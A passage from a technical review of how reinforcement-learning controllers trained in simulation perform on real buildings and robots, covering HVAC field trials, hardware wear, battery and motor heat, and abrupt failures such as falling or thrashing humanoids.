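On hot days, the learned controller had almost no energy advantage and failed to keep the room cool. In one case, it began the morning by cooling with outdoor air and 10 °C chilled water. As the day grew hotter, the water could not remove enough heat, even with the damper at its minimum. The controller should have switched to colder water but did not. After an hour, a separate safety rule, a simple form of fallback controller, lowered the water temperature.

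The reward probably wasn't at fault here. A room one degree outside the permitted range incurred a penalty of 2.5 at each step, while the equipment's energy use normally cost no more than 0.25. Colder water would therefore have scored better if it had brought the room back into range. Guo and colleagues could not establish the cause, but they suggest three possibilities:

- The training data contained too few hot conditions. The team had trained the controller on only four days, which it chose to cover a wide range of temperatures.
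- The room entered a state that was rare or absent in the simulator. Once it was too warm, the air returning to the cooling coil was warmer as well, which increased the load that the coil had to meet.
- Training had not converged properly. Its results varied between attempts and were sometimes poor even in simulation.

The rising load resembles the toy calculation in the control theory section, where a controller performs acceptably until an error takes it outside its training range. Testing the controller in the simulator with the hot day's weather, as Touzani's team did for the unplanned heating, could help separate these explanations. If it also kept the water too warm there, the training would be the more likely cause.

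Guo and colleagues instead used the simulator to compare learning algorithms. Their controller used a deep Q-network (DQN), which scores each option on a fixed list. They gave a new DQN 48 combinations of fan speed, damper opening and water temperature to choose from. They compared it with DDPG, the algorithm Touzani's team had used, which can choose any value within a range. The DQN used 74% more energy than DDPG and sometimes opened the damper fully in hot weather. This supports the idea that training contributed to the failure, but the controller in the real cell had only four options, and the team did not test DDPG on hardware.

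The trial had only three hot days, two with the learned controller and one with the fixed rules. These days are enough to show that the learned controller could fail, but not to estimate how often it would fail in a hot summer. The same mistake could not have happened under the fixed rules, because they always requested the colder water during working hours.

### An early trial against model predictive control

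In *Experimental analysis of simulated reinforcement learning control*, Liu and Henze (2006) trained a controller on a building model and then let it continue learning in a full-scale laboratory building. It controlled when cold was stored in the building's structure and in a separate storage system. The controller reduced operating costs compared with conventional control, but saved less than model predictive control (MPC), which repeatedly optimises future commands using an explicit model.

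Liu and Henze found that the quality of the training model strongly affected the results. An inaccurate model gave the controller "false cues", and the controller needed extensive learning in the real building to correct them. The faulty heating model at FLEXLAB caused a similar problem about 15 years later, despite great improvements in neural networks and computers.

Starting without a model was worse than training in simulation. Liu concludes in his dissertation, *Analytical and experimental comparison of model-based, model-free, and hybrid learning control*, that a controller that learned only from experience took too long to train for commercial use and was sensitive to its learning settings. Model predictive control (MPC) gave the largest savings, but it needed an accurate building model and good weather forecasts, which are hard to get for a complex building. Training in simulation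 was a compromise between the two.

The laboratory rooms also exchanged heat with spaces that the controller did not manage. Khabbazi and Kircher note that Liu and Henze acknowledged this. The heat flow makes the size of the savings less certain, but it would not necessarily change the methods' ranking if it affected them all similarly.

### Where rules are hard to beat

Touzani's efficiency test is the only one of these trials in which a learned controller did worse than rules on its own objectives over a full test. Nagy, Henze and colleagues (2023) offer a likely explanation in *Ten questions concerning reinforcement learning for building energy management*, citing a simulation study in which rules from the same industry guideline performed as well as RL and other advanced methods when the only aim was to use less energy. Experts have refined these rules for years, and a learned controller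 has little left to improve when each decision mainly affects the present.

Learning helps more when a decision affects costs many hours later. *When does deep reinforcement learning pay off in HVAC supervisory control?* (2026) classifies the choice of chilled-water temperature as weakly linked to later conditions and the use of a large storage tank as strongly linked. Touzani's results fit this pattern, since savings were large when stored energy could replace expensive electricity and negligible when the price was constant. But storage also makes some simulator errors more serious, as Prakash's battery test showed.

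Learned controllers beat conventional control in the load-shedding test, on Guo's mild days and in Liu and Henze's trial. Their advantage over good rules may be smaller than the reported figures suggest, because the researchers put more effort into improving the learned controllers. Touzani's team tried 25 combinations of training settings at a time and then several seeds, but does not describe a similar search for better rules. Using the same simulator to adjust the rule-based controller's battery schedule and setpoints would have made the comparison fairer.

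## Deployments in occupied buildings

At FLEXLAB, two controllers could run side by side in identical rooms. Most occupied houses and offices have no identical counterpart, so researchers usually have to test one controller after the other, in different weather. Occupants also open doors, take showers and change the settings, which makes it harder to tell what effect the controller had.

### A simple model of a Swiss office

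*Real building implementation of a deep reinforcement learning controller* (Silvestri, Coraci and colleagues, 2024) describes a controller trained for a 23-square-metre office in Dübendorf, Switzerland, normally used by one or two people. Chilled water flows through pipes in the office's concrete ceiling. The controller set the water valve's opening every five minutes, aiming to keep the room between 22 and 24 °C during working hours while using little cooling.

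The training simulator had only two equations. They treat heat like an electric current, which walls resist and heavy materials store:

C_i dT_i/dt = (T_o − T_i)/R_w + (T_n − T_i)/R_n + (T_s − T_i)/R_s + φ_i Q_sun

C_s dT_s/dt = (T_i − T_s)/R_s − Q_cool + φ_s Q_sun

T_i, T_s, T_o and T_n are the temperatures of the room, the ceiling, the outdoor air and the room next door. C is the heat each part stores per degree, R is the resistance to heat flow, and Q_cool is the cooling power. Q_sun is the sunlight, and φ is the share of it that each part absorbs.

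The team fitted these values to two weeks of measurements. In a later test week, the simulated room temperature had a typical error of 0.59 °C. The model missed peaks in the late afternoon, probably because it left out heat from lights and appliances. A third equation for the outer wall improved the fit to the original two weeks but made the predictions for the test week slightly worse.

The team then simulated a whole summer with the learned controller and six others. Three of the six followed rules that opened the valve fully or closed it. Two were PI controllers, which respond to the current temperature error and the error accumulated over time. The last was an ideal form of MPC. Discomfort is the sum of the degrees outside the permitted range during working hours.

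| Compared with | Learned controller's energy use | Learned controller's discomfort |
|---|---|---|
| Three rule-based controllers | 12% to 51% lower | 20% to 26% lower |
| PI controller aiming for 23 °C | 23% lower | 5% lower |
| PI controller aiming for 24 °C | 68% higher | 40% lower |
| Ideal MPC | 29% higher | About 5% higher |

The 29% figure comes from the paper's summary. In the results section, MPC instead used 29% less energy than the learned controller, which would mean the learned controller used 41% more than MPC.

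The MPC planned with the same equations that simulated the room and had a perfect 24-hour weather forecast, advantages that no real controller can have. Its score is therefore close to the best possible in that simulator. The learned controller used 29% more energy than the MPC, and the best set of rules used about 52% more. A controller can therefore do worse than a near-optimal one in simulation and still beat ordinary rules in a real building.

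Silvestri and colleagues did not test MPC in the real building. They expected it to do worse there than in simulation because its model and forecasts would contain errors. It is unknown whether MPC would still have beaten the learned controller.

### Two months in the real office

The best rule-based controller, which cooled the room before people arrived, ran for six days in late June 2023. The learned controller ran from 1 to 19 July and cut discomfort by 69% while using 9% less cooling. The building's operators then lowered the water temperature from 19 to 18 °C, which raised the available cooling power from about 600 to 750 watts. A newly trained controller ran from 23 July to 21 August and cut discomfort by 68%, but it used more cooling than the rule-based controller.

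Averaged over both periods, the learned controllers used about as much energy as the rules, although they had saved 15% in simulation. Comfort improved much more than it had in simulation. Part of the second controller's improvement may come from the colder water, which was not supplied while the rules were running.

The comparison also depends on how the team allowed for the weather. It multiplied each day's discomfort and cooling by

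η = (average outdoor temperature / that day's temperature) × (average sunlight / that day's sunlight)

A day with twice the average sunlight therefore counts half as much. But discomfort does not rise in proportion to sunlight, because it stays at zero until the room passes 24 °C and can then grow quickly. The temperature ratio also depends on where the Celsius scale starts. If the average is 20 °C, a day at 25 °C gets a factor of 0.80, but the same temperatures in kelvins would give 0.98. With only six days of rule-based control for comparison, the trial is good evidence that the learned controller worked in an occupied office and weaker evidence for the 68% figure.

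The controller coped with at least one disturbance that the simulator did not include. On 16 August, someone opened the door to a cooler room, the office temperature dropped sharply, and the controller closed the valve to stop cooling. On hot afternoons, the room drifted about half a degree above the limit even with the valve almost fully open, because the ceiling could not remove enough heat.

### Simulating the missing baseline

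*Practical deployment of reinforcement learning for building controls* (Silvestri, Coraci and colleagues, 2025) describes a controller tested in the same office but trained without a simulator. It first imitated two weeks of recorded commands from a rule-based controller, then continued to learn while it heated the office for two weeks in February and March 2024. The team made up for the lack of a twin room in another way, by using a detailed simulation of the office, a digital twin, to estimate what other controllers would have done in the same weather.

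As a check, the learned controller's recorded commands were replayed in the digital twin, which predicted 37.4 kWh of heating. The real office had used 37.9 kWh. According to the simulation, the learned controller used about 40% less energy than either of two sets of rules would have. The simulation also predicted that a PI controller would have kept the temperature in range better but used 45% more energy than the learned one.

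This method gives every controller the same weather, but the baseline figures are predictions. The replay showed that the digital twin was accurate for the learned controller's commands, but not that it was accurate for the longer heating periods the rules would have chosen. The comparison may also be slightly unfair to the learned controller. On three mornings, open doors or windows cooled the real office, and the learned controller responded with full heating. The digital twin did not simulate these openings, so the replayed commands added heat that the simulated room did not need, while the rules and the PI controller could respond to the simulated temperature.

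### Underfloor heating in a Madrid house

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Heat Pump and Underfloor Heating Control*, Manjavacas, Suárez-Caro and colleagues (2026) tested a commercial controller design in an occupied three-storey house in Madrid. Every 30 minutes, the controller chose the temperature of the water leaving the heat pump and which rooms' valves to open. It had trained in a detailed digital twin of the house, with random changes to the weather and the occupants' settings.

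The controller ran from 24 March to 5 April 2026 without further training on the real house. Temperatures mostly stayed within the occupants' chosen ranges. The clearest exceptions were brief peaks of less than 1 °C above the limit in a bathroom and dressing area. Other rooms also came close to their upper limits or passed them, often while their valves were fully closed, and the controller had no way to cool them. The team attributes the high temperatures mainly to spring sunshine, which the digital twin had difficulty reproducing.

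The controller's main weakness in simulation was that one bedroom fell up to 2 °C below its temperature range in the coldest months, and the trial did not test this. The trial did include five days in April, which were outside the controller's training because the simulated heating season ended in March and the month was one of the network's inputs.

The team made considerable adjustments that the term "zero-shot" does not cover. Two sensor readings used in the first simulations were not available in the house, so the team retrained the controller without them. Measured sunlight and outdoor humidity also differed from the weather file, so the team changed the simulated values to match the measurements better. Simulated indoor humidity was still wrong because the simulator left out showers taken with the bathroom door open. This error could affect the heating, since an analysis of the network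 showed that humidity was one of the strongest influences on its commands. The team added bursts of moisture to the digital twin and let them spread between rooms.

The trial had no measured baseline because, according to Manjavacas and colleagues, underfloor heating responds so slowly that the effects of one controller would carry over into the next one's test. They write that simulations had confirmed savings over conventional controls, but they give no figures for the comparison. The deployment therefore shows that the controller could run the house in mild weather, but not that it saved energy.

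### Slow valves and lost commands

The valves in the Madrid house took one to two minutes to open or close, whereas the simulated valves moved instantly. That delay would be disastrous for a walking robot, but it hardly matters in a heated floor, because the valve is still in the right position for at least 28 minutes of each 30-minute interval and the floor changes temperature much more slowly than the valve moves.

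Lost commands caused a longer delay. The valve relays received commands over Wi-Fi, which their metal enclosure could block. A relay that missed a command left its valve where it was until the next decision, up to half an hour later. If the command was to close, the floor kept taking in heat that would reach the room later. The team does not report how often this happened or how much it affected comfort.

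The Swiss office fell back to its default controls if it lost contact with the remote computer. To stay in control, the computer had to send a signal that switched between true and false every 30 seconds. Silvestri and colleagues excluded days with 2.5 hours or more of lost connection, several of which fell in the final weeks of the 2023 trial. Excluding them gives a fairer test of the learned controller but omits part of what the occupants experienced. The remaining days could also include up to 2.5 hours under the default controls.

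If a request for more heat is lost but the software records it as carried out, a controller that keeps learning can learn from the cold room that heating does not warm it. Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control*, recommend reading the setting back from the thermostat before using the data for learning. In their own trial, five failures of outside data services or measuring equipment stopped the learned controller for about seven days in total. They also cite an earlier comparison in a commercial test building, where controller failures often came from communication errors rather than the control algorithms.

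### RL and MPC in the same house

Mulayim and colleagues tested both methods in an occupied 1920s house in Indiana, each for about a month. The controllers set the thermostat of a heat pump, which had less efficient electric heaters as a backup.

The RL controller learned a small thermal model and a set of priorities by imitating a month of recorded operation, not by training in a simulator, and it continued to adjust both during the trial. Every hour it used the model to plan the next 24 hours, much as the MPC did. The team did use simulations to choose how heavily the reward should penalise discomfort. The trial's results are therefore evidence about RL in homes, but only indirect evidence about sim-to-real transfer.

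The baseline was the house's existing thermostat control. Savings appear with their 95% confidence intervals.

| | Existing control | MPC | RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days analysed | 65 | 23 | 23 |
| Average indoor temperature | 19.9 °C | 19.1 °C | 18.3 °C |
| Energy saved, adjusted for outdoor temperature | – | 18.1% (4.4 to 30.9) | 20.9% (2.6 to 38.4) |
| Energy saved, adjusted for indoor and outdoor temperature | – | 11.3% (7.3 to 15.2) | 8.0% (4.1 to 11.9) |
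| Occupants predicted to be dissatisfied | 7.3% | 9.9% | 13.5% |

Much of the saving came from keeping the house cooler. The team modelled daily energy use as proportional to the difference between indoor and outdoor temperature, minus 9.76 °C for free heat from sunlight, people and appliances. On a day at 0 °C, lowering the indoor temperature from 19.9 to 18.3 °C would by itself cut energy use by

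1 − (18.3 − 9.76) / (19.9 − 9.76) = 16%

Part of the saving came from lower indoor temperatures, which the occupants could have achieved by turning down the thermostat. Adjusting for indoor temperature removes that part and leaves the saving from more efficient operation, such as less use of the backup heaters. With or without this adjustment, the difference between model predictive control (MPC) and reinforcement learning (RL) was too small to distinguish from chance. The baseline and MPC data came from the winter of 2022–23, while the RL trial took place in early 2025.

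The occupants reported discomfort three times under RL. The first report came on the second day, after the controller had let the house get cold. The controller then quickly learned to give comfort more weight. The other two reports came in mid-February, when both the thermostat setting and the room were at 18 °C, the temperature the occupants had requested for that time. A controller that followed their stated preferences perfectly would have produced the same conditions.

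Sunlight was a problem here too. In the RL controller's model, the estimated area through which sunlight warms the house drifted below zero, as if sunshine cooled the house. The controller still saved energy. Its training data had mostly constant temperature settings, which provide little information about how fast the house warms and cools, while the MPC's data included nightly reductions. The thermostat also used its own sensor, in a different place from the controllers' sensor, and often stopped the heating earlier than planned.

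### How accurate the building model has to be

The successes with imperfect models are consistent with *How Accurate Do Building Simulations Need to Be for AI-Based HVAC Control?*, from Columbia University's Building Energy Research Laboratory (2025). Researchers there trained controllers on four simulations of one test house, with heat-loss rates that differed by roughly 30%. The controllers learned different strategies, but all kept the temperature within 1 °C of the target, both in simulation and in the real house.

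Feedback can correct such an error. Suppose a simulated house needs 4 kilowatts of heating to stay at its target temperature, 20 °C above the air outside. The controller supplies 4 kilowatts at the target and adds 2 more for each degree the house falls below it. If the real house loses heat 30% faster, its temperature settles only about half a degree below the target.

The Columbia researchers limit their conclusion to basic temperature control. The real house stored more heat than in any of the simulations, and the researchers expect such errors to matter more when a controller has to shift energy use to cheaper hours. If a house stores twice as much heat as its model, warming it by one degree before a price rise takes about twice as much extra energy. A controller that starts preheating just in time in simulation would then start too late in the real house. The test house belongs to the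 laboratory, and the account of the study does not mention occupants.

A model can also be too rough for temperature control. In *Evaluating Reduced Order Models for Training Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Kerr and Howard trained controllers on four simplified models of a commercial building, then tested them in a detailed simulation. The controller trained on the most complete model followed the daily temperature schedule, though less closely than intended. Those trained on simpler models left the building consistently too hot or too cold. Kerr and Howard attribute this to poorly represented heat storage. The Swiss office model was also simple, but the team had fitted it to measurements and included a separate equation for the ceiling, where the cooling system stored cold.

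A controller trained on an inaccurate model can keep a building comfortable and still waste energy. Before the Madrid trial, Manjavacas and colleagues tested a controller in versions of a simulated house with worse insulation, windows and air leaks than the one it had trained on. The average temperature error stayed near 0.1 °C in most versions and reached about 0.5 °C in the worst, but energy use rose in every one. Some of that increase was unavoidable because the house lost more heat. The test did not include a controller trained on the altered house, so we can't tell how much of the increase came from the inaccurate model.

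### Deployments that did worse than the existing controls

The Indiana RL controller made the house less comfortable than the existing controller did, which makes it the clearest case of a learned controller doing worse on an important measure. The second controller in the Swiss office used more cooling than the rule-based controller, though the water was colder and comfort was better. There are no reports from these trials of occupants or owners having a learned controller removed.

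Before the main trial, Mulayim and colleagues had planned to use an existing RL method called Gnu-RL, but found it unworkable in the house and had to modify it heavily. After the trial, they reused their MPC software for summer cooling without retuning it. Setup took only two days, but the new model was not accurate enough to match the earlier savings. Conventional model-based control can therefore also fail to transfer, even within the same house.

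Several other simulator-trained controllers did better than existing controls. Silvestri's team describes a controller, trained on a calibrated model, that cut heating demand in an office with radiant heating by about 18% over three months compared with the old rules. Few occupants used the app meant to collect their comfort ratings. Mulayim's team lists three simulator-trained deployments in residential settings. Two, in a demonstration building in Dübendorf, saved 27% over five days and 26% to 32% over 30 days against measured baselines. The third, in a house in Tennessee, cut costs by 11% to 21% over five days, but only against a simulated baseline.

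All of these trials were short compared with a year. Kannari, Wessberg and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement learning for control and optimization of real buildings*, conclude that the lack of long-term studies leaves the reliability of such controllers uncertain. The simulated cold bedroom in Madrid suggests that a controller that works in July or during a mild spring may fail in January.

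## Repeated runs over weeks: wear, heat and battery drain

Even when a robot's task and surroundings stay the same, its motors heat up, its battery drains and its gears wear as it runs, while the network that controls it stays fixed. Researchers name these changes as causes of failure more often than they measure them. Aljalbout and colleagues include all three among the sources of the reality gap and explain how each one acts, but cite no measurements of how much they reduce performance. Muratore and colleagues could only suggest gear wear as a reason for their cart's failures.

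### Changes within minutes and over months

A battery's voltage falls in two ways. It sags whenever the robot draws a large current:

V = V₀ − I R_b

Here V₀ is the voltage at rest, I is the current and R_b is the battery's internal resistance. A 60-volt battery with a resistance of 0.1 ohms loses 6 volts at 60 amps and recovers when the current drops. V₀ also falls as the battery drains, and R_b rises with age and in the cold.

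The loss matters most at high speed. From the motor equation in the first section, the largest steady torque is

τ_max = k_t (V − k_e ω) / R

At 80% of the motor's top speed, the opposing voltage k_e ω equals 80% of the supply voltage V. A 10% drop in V then halves the available torque, whereas at a standstill it reduces torque by at most 10%. A robot with a low battery may therefore walk normally but fail when it sprints.

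Heat raises R in the same formula. The resistance of copper rises by about 0.4% per degree, so a motor whose windings warm from 20 to 100 °C loses roughly a quarter of its maximum torque at any given speed. Gear friction usually falls, because grease thins as it warms. An engineer who measures friction on a cold robot may therefore set it too high in the simulator.

Temperature also affects sensors. The Shadow Hand's fingertip sensors measure the pressure of fluid in a small balloon, and Andrychowicz and colleagues note that the reading depends on air pressure and temperature as well as touch. This is partly why the sensors were hard to simulate.

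Backlash, the play between gear teeth or the slack in a tendon, grows more slowly. If a joint has 1 degree of play and the motor crosses the gap at 50 degrees per second, the joint responds 20 milliseconds late whenever it changes direction. A delay of the same length made the stiff loop in the control theory section oscillate, but that delay affected every command, not only reversals.

| Change | Typical timescale | What reverses it |
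|---|---|---|
| Voltage sag under load | Less than a second | Drawing less current |
| Heat in motors and gears | Minutes | Rest |
| Battery discharge | Tens of minutes to hours | Recharging |
| Sensor drift | Seconds to weeks | Recalibration |
| Loose screws, damaged cables | Days to weeks | Repair |
| Worn gears, tendons and rubber, ageing battery | Months | New parts |

A long enough test on a single day can show the effects of heat and battery discharge. Detecting wear takes repeated tests over weeks or months, with temperature and battery charge kept the same from test to test.

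### Breakages and repairs on robot hands

Most of the documented hardware problems were broken parts. Andrychowicz and colleagues call breakage one of the main challenges in their work with the Shadow Hand. The joint that tilts the wrist broke most often, probably because it carries the largest load. Repairs took time and often changed the hand, so the team had to collect its main results at different times. Differences between those results may therefore be partly due to the hand's condition.

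For the Rubik's Cube experiment, Akkaya and colleagues made the hand more durable. The tension in a tendon equals the joint torque divided by the pulley radius, so they fitted a larger pulley at the wrist to reduce it. The wrist tendon then lasted more than three times as long as it typically had, and new tensioners made the finger tendons last five to ten times as long. The team also manually set each motor's torque limit to the lowest value at which the hand still reliably reached a series of commanded positions. This worked better than automatic methods at preventing damage and keeping performance consistent.

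The team also monitored the modified cube's internal sensors, which had an average error of 5.9 degrees. The software reset them before every trial to keep errors from building up. In a separate calibration routine, an operator turned each face through a full circle, stopping every 90 degrees, to check whether the sensors were degrading. Records like these can help an engineer tell whether a problem comes from sensor drift or a worn finger.

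In *DeXtreme*, Handa, Allshire and colleagues (2022) repeated OpenAI's block-turning task with the Allegro Hand, a cheaper four-fingered hand with a motor at each joint. Some of the ribbon cables connecting its joints broke or burned, and in one run smoke came out of the hand. The team regularly replaced cables and tightened screws, and rested the hand for a few hours after every 10 to 15 trials. They also smoothed the network's commands more heavily than in training, partly to protect the hardware.

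Such breakages show that trials can damage a robot, but not that simulation-trained controllers perform badly on ageing hardware, since a burnt cable would disable a joint under any controller. The damage also depends on the hand's design. *All the Feels* (2022) describes a 3D-printed hand, the D'Manus, whose versions ran for a total of over 10,000 hours in 12 months with five breakages, or about one per 2,000 hours. One copy ran for 400 hours without breaking, as would be expected at that rate.

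Breakage rates can be hard to establish. *RBO Hand 3* (2022), on a soft hand with inflatable actuators, estimates that the actuators last at least 60 hours in continuous use, but there were too few failures to calculate a reliable average lifetime. The estimate doesn't show whether a controller's performance declined between breakages.

### The same controller on different days

Handa and colleagues came closer to measuring this by running the same networks on different days, with ten trials a day. The table gives the average number of target orientations reached in a row. It lists the days by score because the team does not say which came first.

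| Test | Highest day | Middle day | Lowest day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained with automatic randomization | 27.8 | 26.6 | 20.8 |
| Same network, holding each target for 10 readings | 21.0 | 20.1 | 16.6 |
| Network trained with hand-chosen randomization | 14.8 | 11.9 | 10.0 |

The team concludes that its networks are mostly robust to changes from day to day. The daily averages differ little compared with the scatter within each day, when individual trials of the best network ranged from 1 to 112. But that scatter also makes the test insensitive. Judging by the individual scores, two daily averages for this network would have to differ by about 24 before chance became an unlikely explanation. Its overall average was only 25, so the hand could have lost half its performance without the test detecting it.

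Most of these trials used a hand with what Handa and colleagues call a "worn-out thumb", which had a loose wire at one joint. They repaired it themselves from time to time, but the repairs never lasted. They were surprised that the networks still did so well, and take this as a sign that the networks are robust. They also list the thumb as a possible reason why their results fell short of OpenAI's best. The networks could be robust and still have done worse because of the fault, and trials with a sound thumb would have shown how much it reduced performance. The researchers acknowledge that they have no rigorous experiments to support these observations.

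OpenAI's 2018 network did much worse when Akkaya and colleagues reran it, but they had modified the hand in the meantime, so wear may have contributed little or nothing. The effect of wear is also hard to isolate on most other heavily used robots, because their owners replace worn parts.

### Uneven wear across a group of arms

Identical machines can also wear differently. Levine and colleagues found that the grippers on their robot arms wore unevenly over several months of grasping. Photographs from the end of the experiment show clear differences in the grippers' shape and appearance, but the team did not compare each arm's success rate with its wear.

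Levine and colleagues trained the network on real grasps and retrained it four times while collecting them, so its training data came from grippers in many states of wear. They credit this variety with making the network tolerant of small hardware differences. A simulator that contains only a new gripper lacks this variety, so the result is weak evidence about simulation-trained controllers. It does suggest varying the shape and friction of the simulated fingers as a remedy.

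### Voltage and heat in running robots

Fast-running robots should be especially sensitive to voltage. In the motor model that Tao and colleagues used for BlackPanther2, the top speed of an unloaded motor is

ω_max = 0.95 V_bus / (√3 N ψ)

V_bus is the supply voltage, nominally 60 volts, and the factor 0.95 keeps 5% of it in reserve. If the real supply fell by 10%, the simulated motor would be faster than the real one despite this reserve. The team did not test the robot on a draining battery. The robot's outdoor run covered 100 metres in 11.67 seconds, so the close match between simulated and measured torques is weak evidence of how the robot would run after an hour of use.

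Miller and colleagues mention that a simulator of Spot could include the effects of temperature and charge on the power supply, but they fitted neither effect. They also did not vary the battery's charge to test whether power limits caused the robot's slow leg swings. Tao and colleagues nevertheless cite the Spot study as one that models battery voltage, which can make the effect seem better studied than it is.

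Evidence about heat is also indirect. The burnt cables on the Allegro Hand and the overheating motors on the Neuroflight drone show that learned controllers can generate damaging heat, but neither case shows how the same controller performs with cold and hot motors.

### Controllers that kept working

The best evidence that a simulation-trained controller can keep working despite wear comes from Hwangbo and colleagues. They ran their controllers unmodified on ANYmal for more than three months, while the robot was also used heavily with other controllers. The team's controllers all continued to perform robustly, even after changes to the robot's weight and one of its drives. The team concludes that the controllers tolerate changes like those caused by wear and tear.

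This is strong evidence that a few months of wear do not usually make such controllers fail. It is weaker evidence that performance stayed the same, because the team does not report matching scores from the beginning and end of the period. The team obtained its published results on the second day of hardware experiments. Repeating the speed-tracking test three months later would have shown whether accuracy had declined.

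Spot may tolerate wear partly because its motor controllers measure the torque they produce and correct it. Miller and colleagues say this reduces the need to model unreliable actuators. If friction in a gear rises, the controllers can supply more current until the motor reaches its limit. The team did not randomize joint friction, damping or torque limits when training the network, so its successful transfer to Spot did not depend on training with simulated joint wear.

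Controllers for robot hands rely more on randomization. Andrychowicz and colleagues varied joint damping between 0.3 and 3 times its normal value, so a joint whose damping doubled with age would still be within the training range. They also simulated the tendon slack that a motor had to take up before the joint moved, and varied it around the amount measured on the real hand. A tendon that stretched until it had much more slack than this would be unlike those the network was trained on.

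The training range may also cover stronger motors better than weaker ones, even though heat and a low battery make motors weaker. In Handa's automatic randomization, the range for motor effort grew to between 0.9 and 2.49 times normal, so the simulated motors could be much stronger than normal but at most 10% weaker.

*Advances, challenges, and opportunities for legged robots* (Frey, Mattamala and colleagues, 2026) describes newer controllers that estimate the robot's properties as it moves and adjust to them, instead of relying on one average solution. In principle, such controllers could adapt to gradual wear without retraining.

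Researchers have also trained controllers to handle sudden faults. *Residual Fault Adaptation for Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation Under Runtime Joint Faults* (2026) introduces faults while a hand is turning an object. Training varies the affected joint and the fault's type, severity and start time. The controller has to infer the fault from how the joints respond to commands. An artificial fault of known size allows a cleaner test than natural wear, but a worn hand may have small faults in many joints at once.

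### An experiment that would measure wear

A direct test would run one unchanged controller on one robot for several months and compare its performance at fixed intervals. To separate wear from the faster changes, the researchers would need to do the following:

- Run each test with the robot cold and fully charged, then again with warm motors, and again with a low battery.
- Before each test, turn off the network and measure every joint's friction, backlash and response time with the same motor commands.
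- Test a second robot of the same model that stays idle between sessions. A drop on both robots would point to the floor, the software or another shared cause.
- Test the robot before and after every repair.
- At the end, replace the worn parts and repeat the first test. If performance recovers, wear was probably the cause.

Running a conventional controller in the same sessions would show whether learned controllers lose more performance. Adding the measured friction and backlash to the simulator would show whether those two changes are enough to explain the loss.

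The number of trials is a practical obstacle. In Handa's tests of the best network, the standard deviation of the scores was about as large as their average, which is what a constant chance of failure at each rotation would produce. In that case, the number of trials needed at the beginning and again at the end is roughly

n = 2 (1.96 + 0.84)² / (ln r)²

where r is the final average divided by the initial one. The constants give an 80% chance of detecting a real change at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a halving takes about 33 trials each time, while detecting a 20% drop takes about 315. With a rest after every 15 trials, 315 trials would need 21 sessions, and the testing itself would wear the hand. A continuous measure, such as the error in each joint's position, would probably need far fewer trials, because every second of movement provides data.

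## Abrupt failure and graceful degradation

As the mismatch between simulator and machine grows, a controller's performance may decline gradually, which engineers call graceful degradation. In an abrupt failure, performance stays close to normal until the mismatch passes a threshold, and then the machine falls, thrashes or trips a protection circuit. A slow change such as wear can therefore end in a sudden failure. A controller can also decline gradually at first and fail abruptly later. Gradual losses tend to disappear when their cause is removed, but a robot that has fallen stays down even after the cause is gone.

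Success rates can hide the difference between abrupt failure and graceful degradation. When Sandha's team raised the latency on their model car, the number of completed laps declined gradually, even though each lap either succeeded or failed.

### Why a room drifts and a biped falls

Let x be a plant's distance from its target and d a constant push from some mismatch. Without control, a simple plant follows

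ẋ = λx + d

If λ is negative, the error x settles at d/|λ|, so doubling the mismatch d doubles the error. If λ is positive, x grows exponentially, eventually doubling every ln 2/λ seconds.

A heated room has a negative λ, because it loses heat faster as it warms. In the earlier example of a house that lost heat 30% faster than its simulator predicted, the temperature settled about half a degree too low. With a 60% error, it would settle about one degree too low.

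A standing biped has a positive λ. If its centre of mass is 0.8 metres above the ground, λ is about √(9.8/0.8) = 3.5 per second. A stiff robot that starts at rest with a lean of 5 degrees reaches 30 degrees in about 0.7 seconds.

Some controlled systems change much faster. A tokamak uses magnetic fields to confine a hot, electrically charged gas, or plasma, in a ring-shaped chamber. Stretching the plasma vertically helps it retain heat but makes it unstable, so small vertical displacements grow. In *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning* (2022), Degrave, Felici and colleagues controlled plasmas in which these displacements had growth rates from 150 to more than 1,400 per second, on TCV, a research tokamak in Switzerland.

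| Plant | Time for a deviation to double without control | Time between commands |
|---|---|---|
| TCV, highly stretched plasma | 0.5 ms | 0.1 ms |
| TCV, moderately stretched plasma | 4.6 ms | 0.1 ms |
| Biped | 200 ms | 20 ms |
| Heated room | Does not double | 5 to 30 minutes |

A fast enough controller can keep a fast plant from failing. The biped's lean doubles in the time its controller takes to issue about ten commands, and the highly stretched plasma's displacement doubles in about five. The plant's speed matters more once control is lost, because an occupant has hours to adjust a thermostat, but an operator cannot stop a robot's fall by pressing a button.

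Thresholds arise because feedback can make an unstable plant behave like a stable one. The stiff loop in the control theory section returns to its target with a delay of 12 milliseconds but oscillates with a delay of 14 milliseconds. The motor's force limit stops the oscillation from growing and leaves a steady tremor. In a biped, the same kind of limit can make a fall unavoidable.

Many learned controllers send targets to a conventional lower-level loop, such as the PD loop in a legged robot. If the network stops, this loop can hold the last target it received. That is safe for a standing four-legged robot or a building's valve, but a biped in mid-stride will probably fall. If the network outputs a bad target, the loop follows it as accurately as a good one.

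Some of Hwangbo's ANYmal networks could produce very large commands in unfamiliar states because their activation functions had no upper limit. Limiting the output would restrict the size of a wrong command but not correct its direction.

### Thrashing robots and falls at races

In July 2025, a video appeared of a Unitree H1, a 47 kg humanoid, flailing as it hung from a crane until the whole apparatus crashed to the ground near technicians. Cix Liv of the robot-combat company REK, who posted the clip, said the team had run a full-body controller while the robot's feet were off the ground (Ngo, 2025, *'Fighter' humanoid robot thrashes violently, sparking safety fears*).

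The explanation is plausible because a controller that has learned to balance by pushing against the floor may keep commanding large corrections in the air, where it has nothing to push against and they have little effect on the robot's tilt. But Liv's account doesn't describe how the controller was trained or include any recorded commands. Ngo adds that nobody had independently verified the clip and that some viewers suspected a publicity stunt.

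A similar clip from May 2025 shows another H1 thrashing on a test frame in an unidentified Chinese factory. Engineers switched it off, and nobody was hurt. heise's *Malfunction* suggests that an error in the code caused the thrashing, while New Atlas' *Why did this humanoid robot go nuts and nearly injure its handlers?* repeats a theory that the tether made the robot react as if it were falling. Unitree had not confirmed any explanation. Fox News later placed REK's robot in a Chinese factory, apparently merging the two incidents.

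Neither clip is good evidence of a failed transfer from simulation, but they do raise a practical problem. A safety harness that protects a robot from falls can also remove the ground contact its controller needs.

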